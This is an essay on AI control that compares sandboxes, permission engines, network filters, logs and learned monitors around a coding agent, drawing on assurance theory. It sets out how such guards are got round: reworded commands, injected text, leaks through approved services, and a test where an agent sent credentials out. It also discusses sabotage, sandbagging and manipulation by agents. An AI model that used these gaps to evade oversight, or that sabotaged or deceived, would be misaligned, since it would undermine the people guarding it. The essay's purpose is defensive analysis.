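# Sandboxes, permissions and logs as the verifiable parts of AI control

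## What does assuring the software around an AI model mean?

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm an AI system could do, even if the system is trying to do harm. It differs from alignment, which works on the model itself so that it does not aim at harm. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, gives the usual reason for wanting both: models still misbehave occasionally despite progress in alignment, so something has to detect and stop them.

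Some control safeguards are themselves trained models, such as learned monitors, which judge whether another model's actions or reasoning are harmful. Others, such as sandboxes, permission checks, network restrictions and logs, are ordinary software, meaning human-readable code that has a stated specification and whose behaviour does not come from training. Engineers have long experience of showing that ordinary software in aircraft and other critical systems does what it should, and the hope is that some of this experience carries over to these safeguards.

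### A coding agent and the layers around it

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on files, networks or other systems. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated library in an online shop's code and get the tests passing again. The agent has to read the project's files, run the tests and fetch the new library from a package registry on the web.

An AI model produces text, some of which requests actions such as reading a file or running a command. An ordinary program, called the harness, passes each request to the right tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, written for users of Anthropic's coding agent, explains that the model never touches the machine itself. Other software can therefore intervene before a tool carries out a request.

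Before anything runs, a permission check compares the request with a list of rules. OpenAI (2026) published several of the rules it uses for Codex, its coding agent. One lets the agent view or list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, and another lets it inspect the state of a server cluster. Administrators can block particular dangerous commands or hold them until someone approves. The shop agent's command to run the tests would match a rule and go ahead.

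But that command may start a dozen other programs, and the permission check has seen only the line of text that launched them. The sandbox deals with this. It is a boundary that the operating system enforces on a program while it runs, so it holds, as Anthropic points out in its documentation of Claude Code, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. By default a sandboxed command there can write to the project's directory and a temporary one, and the programs it starts live under the same limits. (The developer has to switch the sandbox on.)

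The network filter applies the same idea to connections. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested host against a list of allowed hosts. The shop's package registry would be on that list. The file and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys if its connections were not limited, and could break out of the sandbox and reach the network if its file access were not limited.

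The harness can also keep a log. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for Codex, lists the kinds of events Codex can record, including each decision to approve or deny a tool, whether a user or the configuration made that decision, and what the tool returned. A log lets someone reconstruct later what the agent did, but does not prevent the agent from doing it. Reconstruction requires that someone turned the log on beforehand (Codex does not export these records by default) and that nobody has altered it since.

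Developers also use learned monitors alongside these layers, to check actions either before or after they happen. Claude Code's auto mode checks them before. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed order: explicit rules settle most of the requests they match, then most reads and edits inside the project go ahead, and a trained classifier judges nearly everything left. Codex has a similar reviewer, which checks only actions that already need approval. OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents reviews actions after they happen, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, although faster checking might one day let it act beforehand.

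A guard is a component that checks another component's actions as they happen and can block or override them. The permission check, the proxy and a classifier whose approval the agent needs are all guards. A log is not a guard, and neither is a monitor that reviews work after it is done. A guard can be ordinary software or an AI model, so "guard" and "ordinary software" are not interchangeable terms.

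Suppose the developer types "don't push anything until I've looked", where pushing means sending the changed code to the shared repository. The classifier in auto mode treats this as a reason to block a push. But the instruction isn't stored as a rule. The classifier finds it again in the transcript at every check, so it can be lost when the harness shortens a long transcript. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. A deny rule can't include the condition "until I've looked", but anyone can read the rule and work out which commands it will match next month.

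### A claim with a bound

Suppose the shop's owners hire a team to attack the sandbox for two weeks, and the team finds no way out. That result is encouraging, but it covers only those two weeks. Assurance requires justified confidence that a stated failure will happen no more often than a stated bound. The failure must be described precisely, such as "a command run by the agent sends data to a host that is not on the list". An assurance claim must also specify the setting, including the software's version and configuration, and give a number for the bound with grounds for believing it.

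The natural measure of a guard is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one occasion when it is needed. Say the shop agent makes fifty attempts a year to reach a forbidden host. If the filter fails at most once in 10,000 demands, the owners should expect no more than 50 × 1/10,000 = 0.005 failures a year, or one every 200 years. If the bound is one in a hundred, they should expect up to one failure every two years. The two filters might look identical to the hired team, because a filter that fails on one attempt in a hundred, independently each time, would still block all of fifty attempts about 60% of the time.

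The calculation overstates the filter's reliability because it treats the agent's attempts as random. An agent that is trying to do harm chooses its attempts and can reuse any that work. To be useful for AI control, a bound has to cover attempts the agent chooses.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the assurance of critical systems for decades, cite an aviation example of such a bound in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the requirement that a failure should not be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. They also stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods cannot provide it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance more loosely, as grounds for sufficient confidence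 that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Whoever has to accept the system must decide what numbers count as "sufficient" and "unacceptable", which may suit a general procurement process but does not let anyone compare a proxy with a classifier.

The document that carries a claim of this sort is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The setting matters because the hazards lie there. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and never certifies software on its own. They describe the traditional route to a safety case in eight steps, and the shop agent can go through them too:

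1. Describe the environment: the developer's machine, the passwords and keys on it, the package registry, the people involved.
2. State what the system is to do, which is to update the library and get the tests to pass.
3. Look for hazards. One is that customer records leave the company.
4. Turn the hazards into safety requirements with tolerable failure rates, such as the bound on forbidden connections.
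5. Check that those requirements really do deal with the hazards.
6. Specify how the system is to work, including the sandbox, the proxy and its list.
7. Verify that the specification and the code meet the safety requirements, either in advance (by proof, for instance) or at runtime with a guard.
8. Assemble the whole into an argument that an outsider can challenge.

Most people who speak of "verified software" mean the seventh step, but a lot can go wrong at the fifth. If the list of permitted hosts includes a site where anyone may upload files, the proxy can follow the list perfectly and still let customer records out. Checking the proxy against its specification would not reveal this, because the error is in the requirement, not the code.

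Every claim also has a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For the claim about forbidden hosts, the base includes the operating system, the sandbox program, the proxy, the file that holds the list, and the part of the harness that starts each command inside the sandbox. This approach is attractive because the base doesn't include the model. It does include the settings files, because a command that could rewrite them could grant itself permissions. Claude Code's sandbox therefore denies writes to them.

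A trusted base can grow without anyone much noticing. In auto mode, the model may name extra hosts for a single command, and the classifier decides whether to allow access to them. It also decides whether a command that failed inside the sandbox may run again outside it. With those settings, the trusted base of what looks like a plain network rule includes a trained model. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator can lock the list of hosts and forbid the retries, and if no commands are exempt from the sandbox, the classifier is no longer part of the trusted base. A claim about everything the agent does adds permission rules to the trusted base, because Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow those rules instead. The University of Vermont warns its users that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts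 everything the agent reads.

### Guarding the model or trusting it

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes two ways of seeking confidence in a system that contains AI. In the dependability perspective, which has the slogan "safe use of AI", developers put little trust in the AI and surround it with simpler parts that check or constrain it. In the trustworthiness perspective, which has the slogan "safe AI", they seek confidence in the AI itself, through its training and through tests of its behaviour.

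Bloomfield and Rushby firmly favor dependability. Engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. Nobody understands a trained model that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone cannot make up for this. They therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box. If a component can have only weak assurance, the design has to include another that compensates, such as a strongly assured guard. In their 2024 paper, they complained that the company and government safety frameworks they had examined did not do this. Those frameworks relied on adversarial testing and adjustments to the model, which they likened to a fox guarding the henhouse.

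The two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, and a system's place on it depends largely on how much conventional engineering it contains relative to AI. Self-driving cars are near one end because they have a lot of conventional engineering around their learned perception. Systems built for a single purpose that AI makes possible, such as logistics, are further along, but their designers can at least list the harms and work out how dependable each part must be. Products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model come next. Bloomfield and Rushby place general models with a prompt and the ability to act on a computer at the far end, and they list programming as one use.

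The shop agent is therefore the kind of case their approach handles least well. A correct change to the shop's code is difficult to specify and to check for, so simple guards have less to check against in the task where the model does most of the work. They acknowledge this difficulty and say that a guard may itself need AI, in which case it should differ in design from the system it watches. This makes the line between the model and the software around it less clear than their slogans suggest. A learned monitor stands outside the agent, as the dependability perspective requires, but relying on it still requires confidence in a trained model.

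Applying their approach to AI control raises a second difficulty. They use the classical definitions, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. An agent that may be trying to cause harm fits neither definition very well, because the attacker is part of the system. A guard in a nuclear plant has to cope with pressure and temperature, whereas a guard around such an agent may have to cope with deliberate attempts to find its weak points.

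AI control also does not depend on all of their conclusions. They call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge developers to stop attempting it. The case for AI control requires only that alignment might fail and that nobody could be sure in advance that it had succeeded.

Two questions remain about the layers around the shop agent. The first is which of them engineers can verify by conventional means, and up to what bound. The second is how much of the risk reduction in a safety case depends on those layers, and how much on learned monitors. A positive answer to the first question tells us little about the second, because even a flawless sandbox would not stop the agent from writing a hidden flaw into the shop's payment code, in a file it has permission to edit.

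## Which parts are ordinary software, and which harms can they stop?

The usual tests for a component that checks what other programs do come from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It knew how to keep outsiders off the machine, but it had no defence against a malicious user who was authorised to log in and could write and run any program. A coding agent that may be trying to do harm is in much the same position as that user.

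Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of permitted uses. Whatever mechanism does the comparing has to meet three requirements:

- It must run on every attempt, without exception (always invoked). Later writers call this complete mediation.
- The programs it checks must have no way to alter it (tamperproof).
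- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson added that any programs that can skip the check become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamperproof and analysable. In GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, but it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too much to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

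Anderson thought break-in teams provided little evidence, though, because when a team fails, the security of the system is still unknown. The shop's owners likewise can't tell from their two quiet weeks whether their system is secure.

### The parts, one at a time

A typed tool interface is a fixed list of actions, each with arguments of a set type. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, a list of four actions. An agent can't request anything that isn't on the list, and the code that handles the list is short. The agent is certain to use the interface only if it has no other route to the outside world, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.

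Adding a general shell tool, which runs any command, undoes most of this, because that one tool can do nearly anything. Similarly, Anderson thought a system that only answered database queries could be made secure on the machines of 1972 if its builders were trustworthy and its users could not write programs.

The shop agent needs a shell to run the tests, so a permission engine has to check its commands. Claude Code's engine applies deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules. Nothing in the model's prompt can change what the rules permit. But shell rules match the text of a command, and a differently worded command can run the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold. The engine is also more complex than a list of rules, because it has to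 split compound commands, strip harmless prefixes and follow redirections. When it can't fully parse a command, it leaves the decision to the user.

A permission engine can also run too late. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws that let Claude Code act on material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads a project's settings.

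The process sandbox does not depend on wording. Its weakness is that it relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which is far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement. Moon and Varshney classify production sandboxes as audited rather than proved, and they cite a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox also decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a careless approval or persuasive injected text can get that process to run a command unsandboxed.

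A virtual machine gives the agent's programs their own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, to reach the real computer. Anthropic uses this design in Cowork, its agent for office work, and exposes only the folders the user selects. The first version kept the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside because any failure to start the virtual machine made the product unusable. It also moved the local tool servers, some of which have to work with programs on the user's computer. Code that the agent writes still runs inside, but a claim about everything Cowork does now has to cover those servers too.

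The egress filter, meaning the proxy and its list of hosts, is small and has a simple rule. Anthropic documents that Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check where data is going but not what the data is. Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisor and other widely used isolation software held up, but a custom proxy failed despite being small. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself, because capable attackers have been probing the older software for years. Meeting Anderson's requirement makes a complete analysis of the filter possible, but someone still has to do that analysis.

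A credential store keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. In Cowork, they stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token that has narrower rights and lasts for one session. The agent can't leak the original keys, but it can still misuse the token, so Cowork's tokens can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

To enforce a spending limit, a guard has to remember past payments. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may transfer at most an amount *c* to any one recipient in a day. The guard keeps a running total, *spent*, for each recipient and day, and allows a payment *v* only if *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*. This guard is easily small enough to analyse, but the trusted base must also include the totals and the clock, because an agent that could reset either would have no cap. Even when enforced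 correctly, a cap per recipient does not stop an agent from paying a thousand recipients, so the shop would also want an overall cap. Rate limits keep similar totals for actions or data.

A shutdown switch needs even less memory. Enforcing Ray's rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access takes one stored bit and a check before every send. It is harder to control everything the agent has started, because stopping the model does not stop a program it left running on another server or cancel a token it has already given that program. A person or a monitor also has to notice the problem and decide when to use the switch.

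A log doesn't block actions, but Anderson's requirements still make sense for it. It should record every action, the agent should be unable to alter it, and the recording code should be simple. Even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions in a tool's output lead an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

### The mixed cases

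In Claude Code's auto mode, a trained classifier approves commands. Ordinary software sends each request to the classifier, waits, and obeys the answer, and engineers could verify all of that. The answer itself comes from a model. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, those in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, points out that no formal specification lists which actions the classifier should refuse after which histories, so engineers can't prove its answers correct and have to rely on such measurements.

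It is better to use the model earlier, to write the rules that conventional code enforces. For example, a language model could translate "the agent may update libraries but must not touch customer data" into a set of permission rules. The code enforces them as predictably as before, but the model may translate the sentence wrongly. *Agent Security* proposes that the sentence and the rules should agree about every action in every situation the system can reach, but concedes that nobody can check this directly while the sentence is ambiguous. ("Touch" might or might not include reading.) Still, the model translates the sentence only once, and a person can read the rules before the agent starts, whereas a classifier makes a new judgement at every action.

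In the third mixed case, a person takes the classifier's place. Software can guarantee that the approval prompt appears and that nothing runs until the user answers, but the protection depends on the answer. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. Adding the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, which lets users give more attention to the ones that remain. Developers can often judge a shell command, but many of Cowork's users lack the expertise, so Anthropic gave them a fixed boundary instead.

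An allowlist looks like pure software, but a rule that admits a complex outside service may permit too much, as may one that admits a site where anyone can upload files. Anthropic treated its list as a filter on destinations until a researcher showed that data could leave through an approved domain. It now treats each entry as a grant of every function the service offers. According to *Agent Security*, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident involved a shared package service that agents were allowed to use and that could make connections the agents were not allowed to make. In Anderson's terms, such a service is part of the security mechanism, regardless of its size or who runs it. The same concern applies to the shop agent's package registry.

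### What a run-time check can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which kinds of rule a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's steps and halting the program when it is about to break a rule. Even a perfect mechanism of this type can enforce only certain kinds, because its decisions can depend only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

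Write σ for an execution, meaning a sequence of steps, and P(σ) for the statement that σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that an enforceable rule has to meet three conditions:

1. It judges each execution separately. A program obeys the rule exactly when P(σ) is true of every execution σ that the program can produce.
2. Violations are permanent. If P is false of a finite execution, it is false of every continuation of that execution.
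3. Violations show up in finite time. If P is false of σ, it is already false of the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*.

Rules that meet all of these are called safety properties. The term is narrower than safety in general and means that some definite bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. "Every customer who pays eventually gets the goods" is not a safety property, because it is never too late to deliver. Some safety properties can't be enforced either. A monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than thirty seconds for the database, because halting a program doesn't stop time from passing.

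Ray extends the analysis to agents whose actions can't be undone. One example is the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A mechanism could enforce this rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrived, but a gate that must release or refuse an irreversible payment immediately can't enforce it.

Secrecy is harder to enforce than access control because it fails the first condition. A message reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single execution. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading any file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it refuses every send in the second. This rule wouldn't work for the shop, whose agent reads files all day and still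 has to reach the package registry.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with a finer rule. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds any outgoing network request, and uses the command's requests to the operating system to work out what the command has read and written. Labels such as "sensitive" follow the data from file to file. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then issues the same upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, so a check on their text could not tell them apart, but the monitor allows the first and blocks the second.

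The monitor can't see how a program uses what it reads, so it assumes that anything read may have ended up in anything written afterwards, which causes some false alarms. On two sets of coding tasks, it stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs and blocked every attack within its scope. The result for attacks depends heavily on how scope is defined. The definition leaves out attacks that involve systems the monitor can't trace, such as a database (though the monitor can refuse those actions altogether), and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues say no formal guardrail can prevent this second kind without making the agent much less useful.

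Some violations can't be seen in any single run. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It offers Tuesday when the clash on Monday is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday when the clash is a confidential interview. Each offer looks innocent because the slot is free, but the difference between them leaks information about the clash. They prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violations of this type, because any run it flagged could also have come from an honest assistant.

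That proof applies to learned monitors too. Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge such a case. The models approved nearly every individual action but flagged the problem when shown both runs together. A guard with enough memory can catch other combinations. In the same work, an agent exceeded the user's consent through a series of permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs, and a guard that tracked the combination eliminated the problem.

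### Rules that code can read

Schneider's conditions concern the form of a rule. A rule can meet them and still be impossible for ordinary software to enforce, because code can't tell whether the rule has been broken. For example, Ray's assistant must not email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. This rule has the right form, since each forbidden email is a definite event, and code can easily check the recipient against the list. But whether a message contains personal information depends on its meaning, and Ray leaves that decision to a judge that sometimes errs.

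Moon and Varshney call a rule boundary-enforceable if a program can check it from the requested action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system, without interpreting language or intent. Their examples of harms these rules can cover include unauthorised network connections, theft of a model's weights, irreversible payments, destructive changes to files or databases, and tampering with monitoring. A formal proof about such a rule can hold for every action the interface lets the agent request. These rules can't cover truthfulness or manipulation, or several of the harms that most concern people who work on AI control.

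"Never save a file that contains a deliberate flaw" has the form of a safety property, but a guard can't enforce it against subtly sabotaged code. The guard can check only the file name and text, while the flaw lies in what the code will do when it runs. A learned monitor might recognise the flaw, but not reliably. Deliberately poor work is even harder to detect, because showing that it is deliberate requires comparing it with what the agent could have produced. An agent can also persuade someone through its ordinary replies, and that person then acts with their own permissions. Finally, an agent can misuse a permitted channel in a way that looks the same from outside as proper use. Code can narrow the channel, but the agent can still use the remaining capacity for either purpose.

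Designers can often replace a rule about what an action means with a stricter one about where the agent can act or how much it can do. Since the shop can't have a rule against sabotage, it can instead forbid any change to the payment code. Stricter rules also prevent more useful work, up to the extreme case of an agent that satisfies every safety property because it isn't allowed to do anything.

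### Nine harms

The table applies to the shop agent and assumes every part works as specified, all the agent's tools run inside the sandbox, and the shop's keys are only in the credential store. "Prevents" means the part stops the harm under those conditions. "Limits" means the part closes some routes to the harm, reduces the damage, or can stop the harm partway.

| Harm | Tool interface and permission engine | Sandbox or virtual machine | Egress filter | Credential store | Spending and rate limits | Shutdown switch | Log |
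|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an unlisted address | limits | limits | prevents | limits | limits | limits | records |
| Deleting files outside the project | limits | prevents | no effect | no effect | no effect | limits | records |
| Leaking the shop's passwords and keys | limits | limits | limits | prevents | no effect | limits | records |
| Paying out more than a set cap | limits | no effect | limits | limits | prevents | limits | records |
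| Rewriting the safeguards' settings | limits | prevents | no effect | limits | no effect | limits | records |
| Sending data through an approved service | limits | limits | no effect | limits | limits | limits | records |
| Inserting a plausible bug into requested code | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | records |
| Doing deliberately poor work | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | records |
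| Persuading a user to do something harmful | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | records |

In the row on unlisted addresses, the agent writes a new test that tries to send the customer table to a server that is not on the list. The permission engine checks only the command to run the tests, which it allows. The sandbox lets the test reach the network only through the proxy. The proxy checks the server's name against the list and refuses the connection, whether the attempt came from malice, a mistake or an attacker's instruction.

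In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, through network controls that apply regardless of intent and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach.

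"Prevents" is accurate only if the proxy covers every way of sending data. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that a rule about sending has to include them all. *Agent Security* describes a case in which Claude Code let a harmless-looking command run without approval, even though the command contacted the network. Checking the filter's logic may take an afternoon, but finding every route that should pass through it is likely to take much longer.

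In the row on plausible bugs, by contrast, the developer has asked for a change to the checkout code, and the agent makes it with a small error in how the code verifies a refund. The permission engine allows the edit because it changes a project file, as the developer wanted, and the sandbox allows the write. The edit involves no connection, key or payment, so the other guards have nothing to check. The tests pass because nobody wrote one for that kind of refund. The log records the exact edit and the time, which will help an investigator who already suspects something.

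The harm comes later, when the shop's own server runs the code with the shop's real permissions. Safeguards around that server, such as a daily cap on refunds, could reduce the damage. The cap would work just as well against a bug as against an agent, provided that it is in code the agent can't edit.

Ordinary software can also examine code before it runs. Schneider's result covers monitors that watch execution and explicitly excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyze everything a program might do. If the shop could state precisely what a valid refund is, a prover might reject the faulty version. Nobody has written such a statement for most of the code that people ask agents to write, so the shop has to rely on human reviewers, more tests and learned monitors.

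## Why can ordinary software be assured when a learned monitor cannot?

Ordinary safeguards won't catch the faulty refund code, so the shop's owners might buy a learned monitor and test it until they know how often it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that such testing can't give them much confidence in the monitor. Their argument starts with conventional software, where testing alone also gives far too little confidence.

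### How far testing goes

Suppose a program has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what to expect next. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. The chance that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

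*n* / (*n* + *t*)

For another *n* hours the chance is 1/2. For another 10*n* hours it is only 1/11.

Aviation requires that an aircraft type have no catastrophic failure in its lifetime, which works out to about one failure per billion flight hours. Engineers relying on testing alone would need to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion would also be failure-free. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

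Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers find and fix the faults that often cause failures first, and the remaining faults can cause them extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

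### What understanding the design adds

Yet airlines fly aircraft whose software has been through perhaps a thousand test flights. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by noting that engineers have also examined the software's requirements, design and code, and have some confidence that it contains no dangerous faults.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and let *q* be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The chance that it survives *n* flights is

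*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

However large *n* becomes, the result never drops below *p*, because software without faults doesn't wear out.

A high *p* is not enough for a regulator, though. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine engineers who are 90% sure that some flight software has no catastrophic faults. Hardly anyone would accept the software if, in the remaining 10% of cases, it had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing disaster on every flight. Test flights therefore have to provide evidence that *q*, the chance of disaster per flight if the software does have such faults, is small.

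Bayesian inference, the usual way to combine the two kinds of evidence, updates a prior belief using the test results. But it needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible value of *q*, and Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon find out how each turned out, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software get very little feedback of this kind.

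Conservative Bayesian inference gets round the problem by asking the experts only for *p*. If the software has survived *r* flights, the chance that it survives another *m* is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^(*r*+*m*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*r*]

and the assessor uses whichever value of *q* makes this lowest. That value is neither very large nor very small, because a large *q* would probably have shown itself in the tests and a tiny one would do little harm afterwards. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the general method as updating every prior that fits the evidence and keeping the worst answer. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

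According to Bloomfield and Rushby, when *p* is 95%, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The formula gives a worst-case probability of about 96% for those further 10*n* hours, compared with 9% for a program nobody understands. Almost all of the 96% comes from *p*. The testing matters more in the short run, where it raises the worst case for the next *n* hours to nearly 99%.

The tenfold factor is useful because a new aircraft type doesn't need evidence for its whole service life before it enters service. If the first year's small fleet will fly 100,000 hours, about 10,000 hours of testing are enough. The first year's flying then supports a claim about the second year's larger fleet, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. It works only if future use resembles past use, and they list software updates and security exposure among the things that could change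 that. A coding agent's software may change every week, and the agent is guarded because it is exposed to attack.

The 95% is itself a judgement. The aircraft software standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software three levels down, but Rushby and colleagues had to propose experiments to find out what value of *p* those objectives justify. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason for giving no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, which is that the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The theory is therefore a reconstruction of why certification works, and certifiers don't do these calculations.

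The safety record of modern aircraft is evidence that ordinary software can be assured. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements and the analysis behind them, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Verification consisted mostly of code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof.

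### Three tasks that depend on understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification, which comes after the requirements are settled, into three tasks called intent, correctness and innocuity. The shop's proxy illustrates each one.

Intent means showing that the specification satisfies the requirements. The requirement is that no command sends data to an unlisted host. Under the specification, the proxy might compare each requested name with the list, refuse any name that isn't there, and refuse everything if it can't read the list. A reviewer can work through the cases and check that these rules are enough, provided the sandbox leaves no other route to the network.

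A program is correct if its code follows the specification. People can show this for a short program by reading and testing the code, and sometimes by proof.

Innocuity concerns any parts of the program that nobody asked for. The proxy probably uses a general networking library, and the shop needs only a small part of it. Engineers have to show that the rest can't do anything unacceptable, perhaps by removing it or showing that nothing calls it.

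None of this carries over to a trained classifier, which has no specification to check it against. Its developers have only the training examples and can only hope that it will treat similar cases similarly. Engineers can verify the code that applies the millions or billions of numbers produced by training, but that code would run just as correctly if the numbers were useless. Of the three properties, innocuity is arguably the hardest to establish. A monitor built on a general language model keeps whatever else the model learned, such as how to write poetry, and nobody can show which parts of this might affect a verdict.

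Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had begun to link concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but judged this well short of the understanding that assurance needs. Their argument about assurance doesn't depend on their other claims about language models, which are much easier to dispute, such as that a model's words have no connection with how the world works. A monitor might catch more attacks than the best human reviewer, but its owners might still have only its test results as a reason to expect this to continue.

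Conservative Bayesian inference can't help either. If *p* is the probability that a monitor never misses a harmful action, then *p* is zero for any monitor that has already missed one, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Its developers can reduce its miss rate of about 17%, but with *p* at zero, the method no longer gives a lower bound above zero on the long-run probability of operating without a miss.

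### Guards that have to perceive

Engineers can still put guards around a component they can't verify. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if AI-free guards check and enforce its critical properties. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guards themselves depend on AI, usually to perceive their surroundings.

Their example of an assuredly guarded system is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace (a geofence). AI flies the aircraft, and a conventional navigation system supplies its position. If the aircraft strays, a conventional guidance system overrides the AI. The guard only has to compare coordinates and does not need to recognise anything.

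A self-driving car is harder to assure. A guard can check each planned manoeuvre against rules about braking and friction that people wrote and verified, but it also needs the positions of pedestrians and other cars, which come from AI perception. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its perception software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never established where she was heading. Because the software never classified her as a pedestrian, even a perfect rule about avoiding pedestrians would not have applied to her.

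Bloomfield and Rushby set out several ways to arrange guards around an AI system. Four of them matter most here:

- Architecture 2 adds a conventional backup guard with its own simple sensing, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Engineers can assure the system against the hazards that the backup covers.
- Architecture 3 has no backup. Its guard checks the AI's planned actions against the same picture of the surroundings that the AI used to plan them. Engineers can verify the guard's rules, but a pedestrian who is missing from the picture is invisible to the guard as well.
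- Architecture 4 has both guards. The assurance still comes from the backup, and the action guard reduces how often the backup has to step in.
- Architecture 7 improves the action guard by having differently designed perception systems contribute to the picture. This gives the guard weak assurance, and so provides some grounds for claiming that the backup will rarely be needed.

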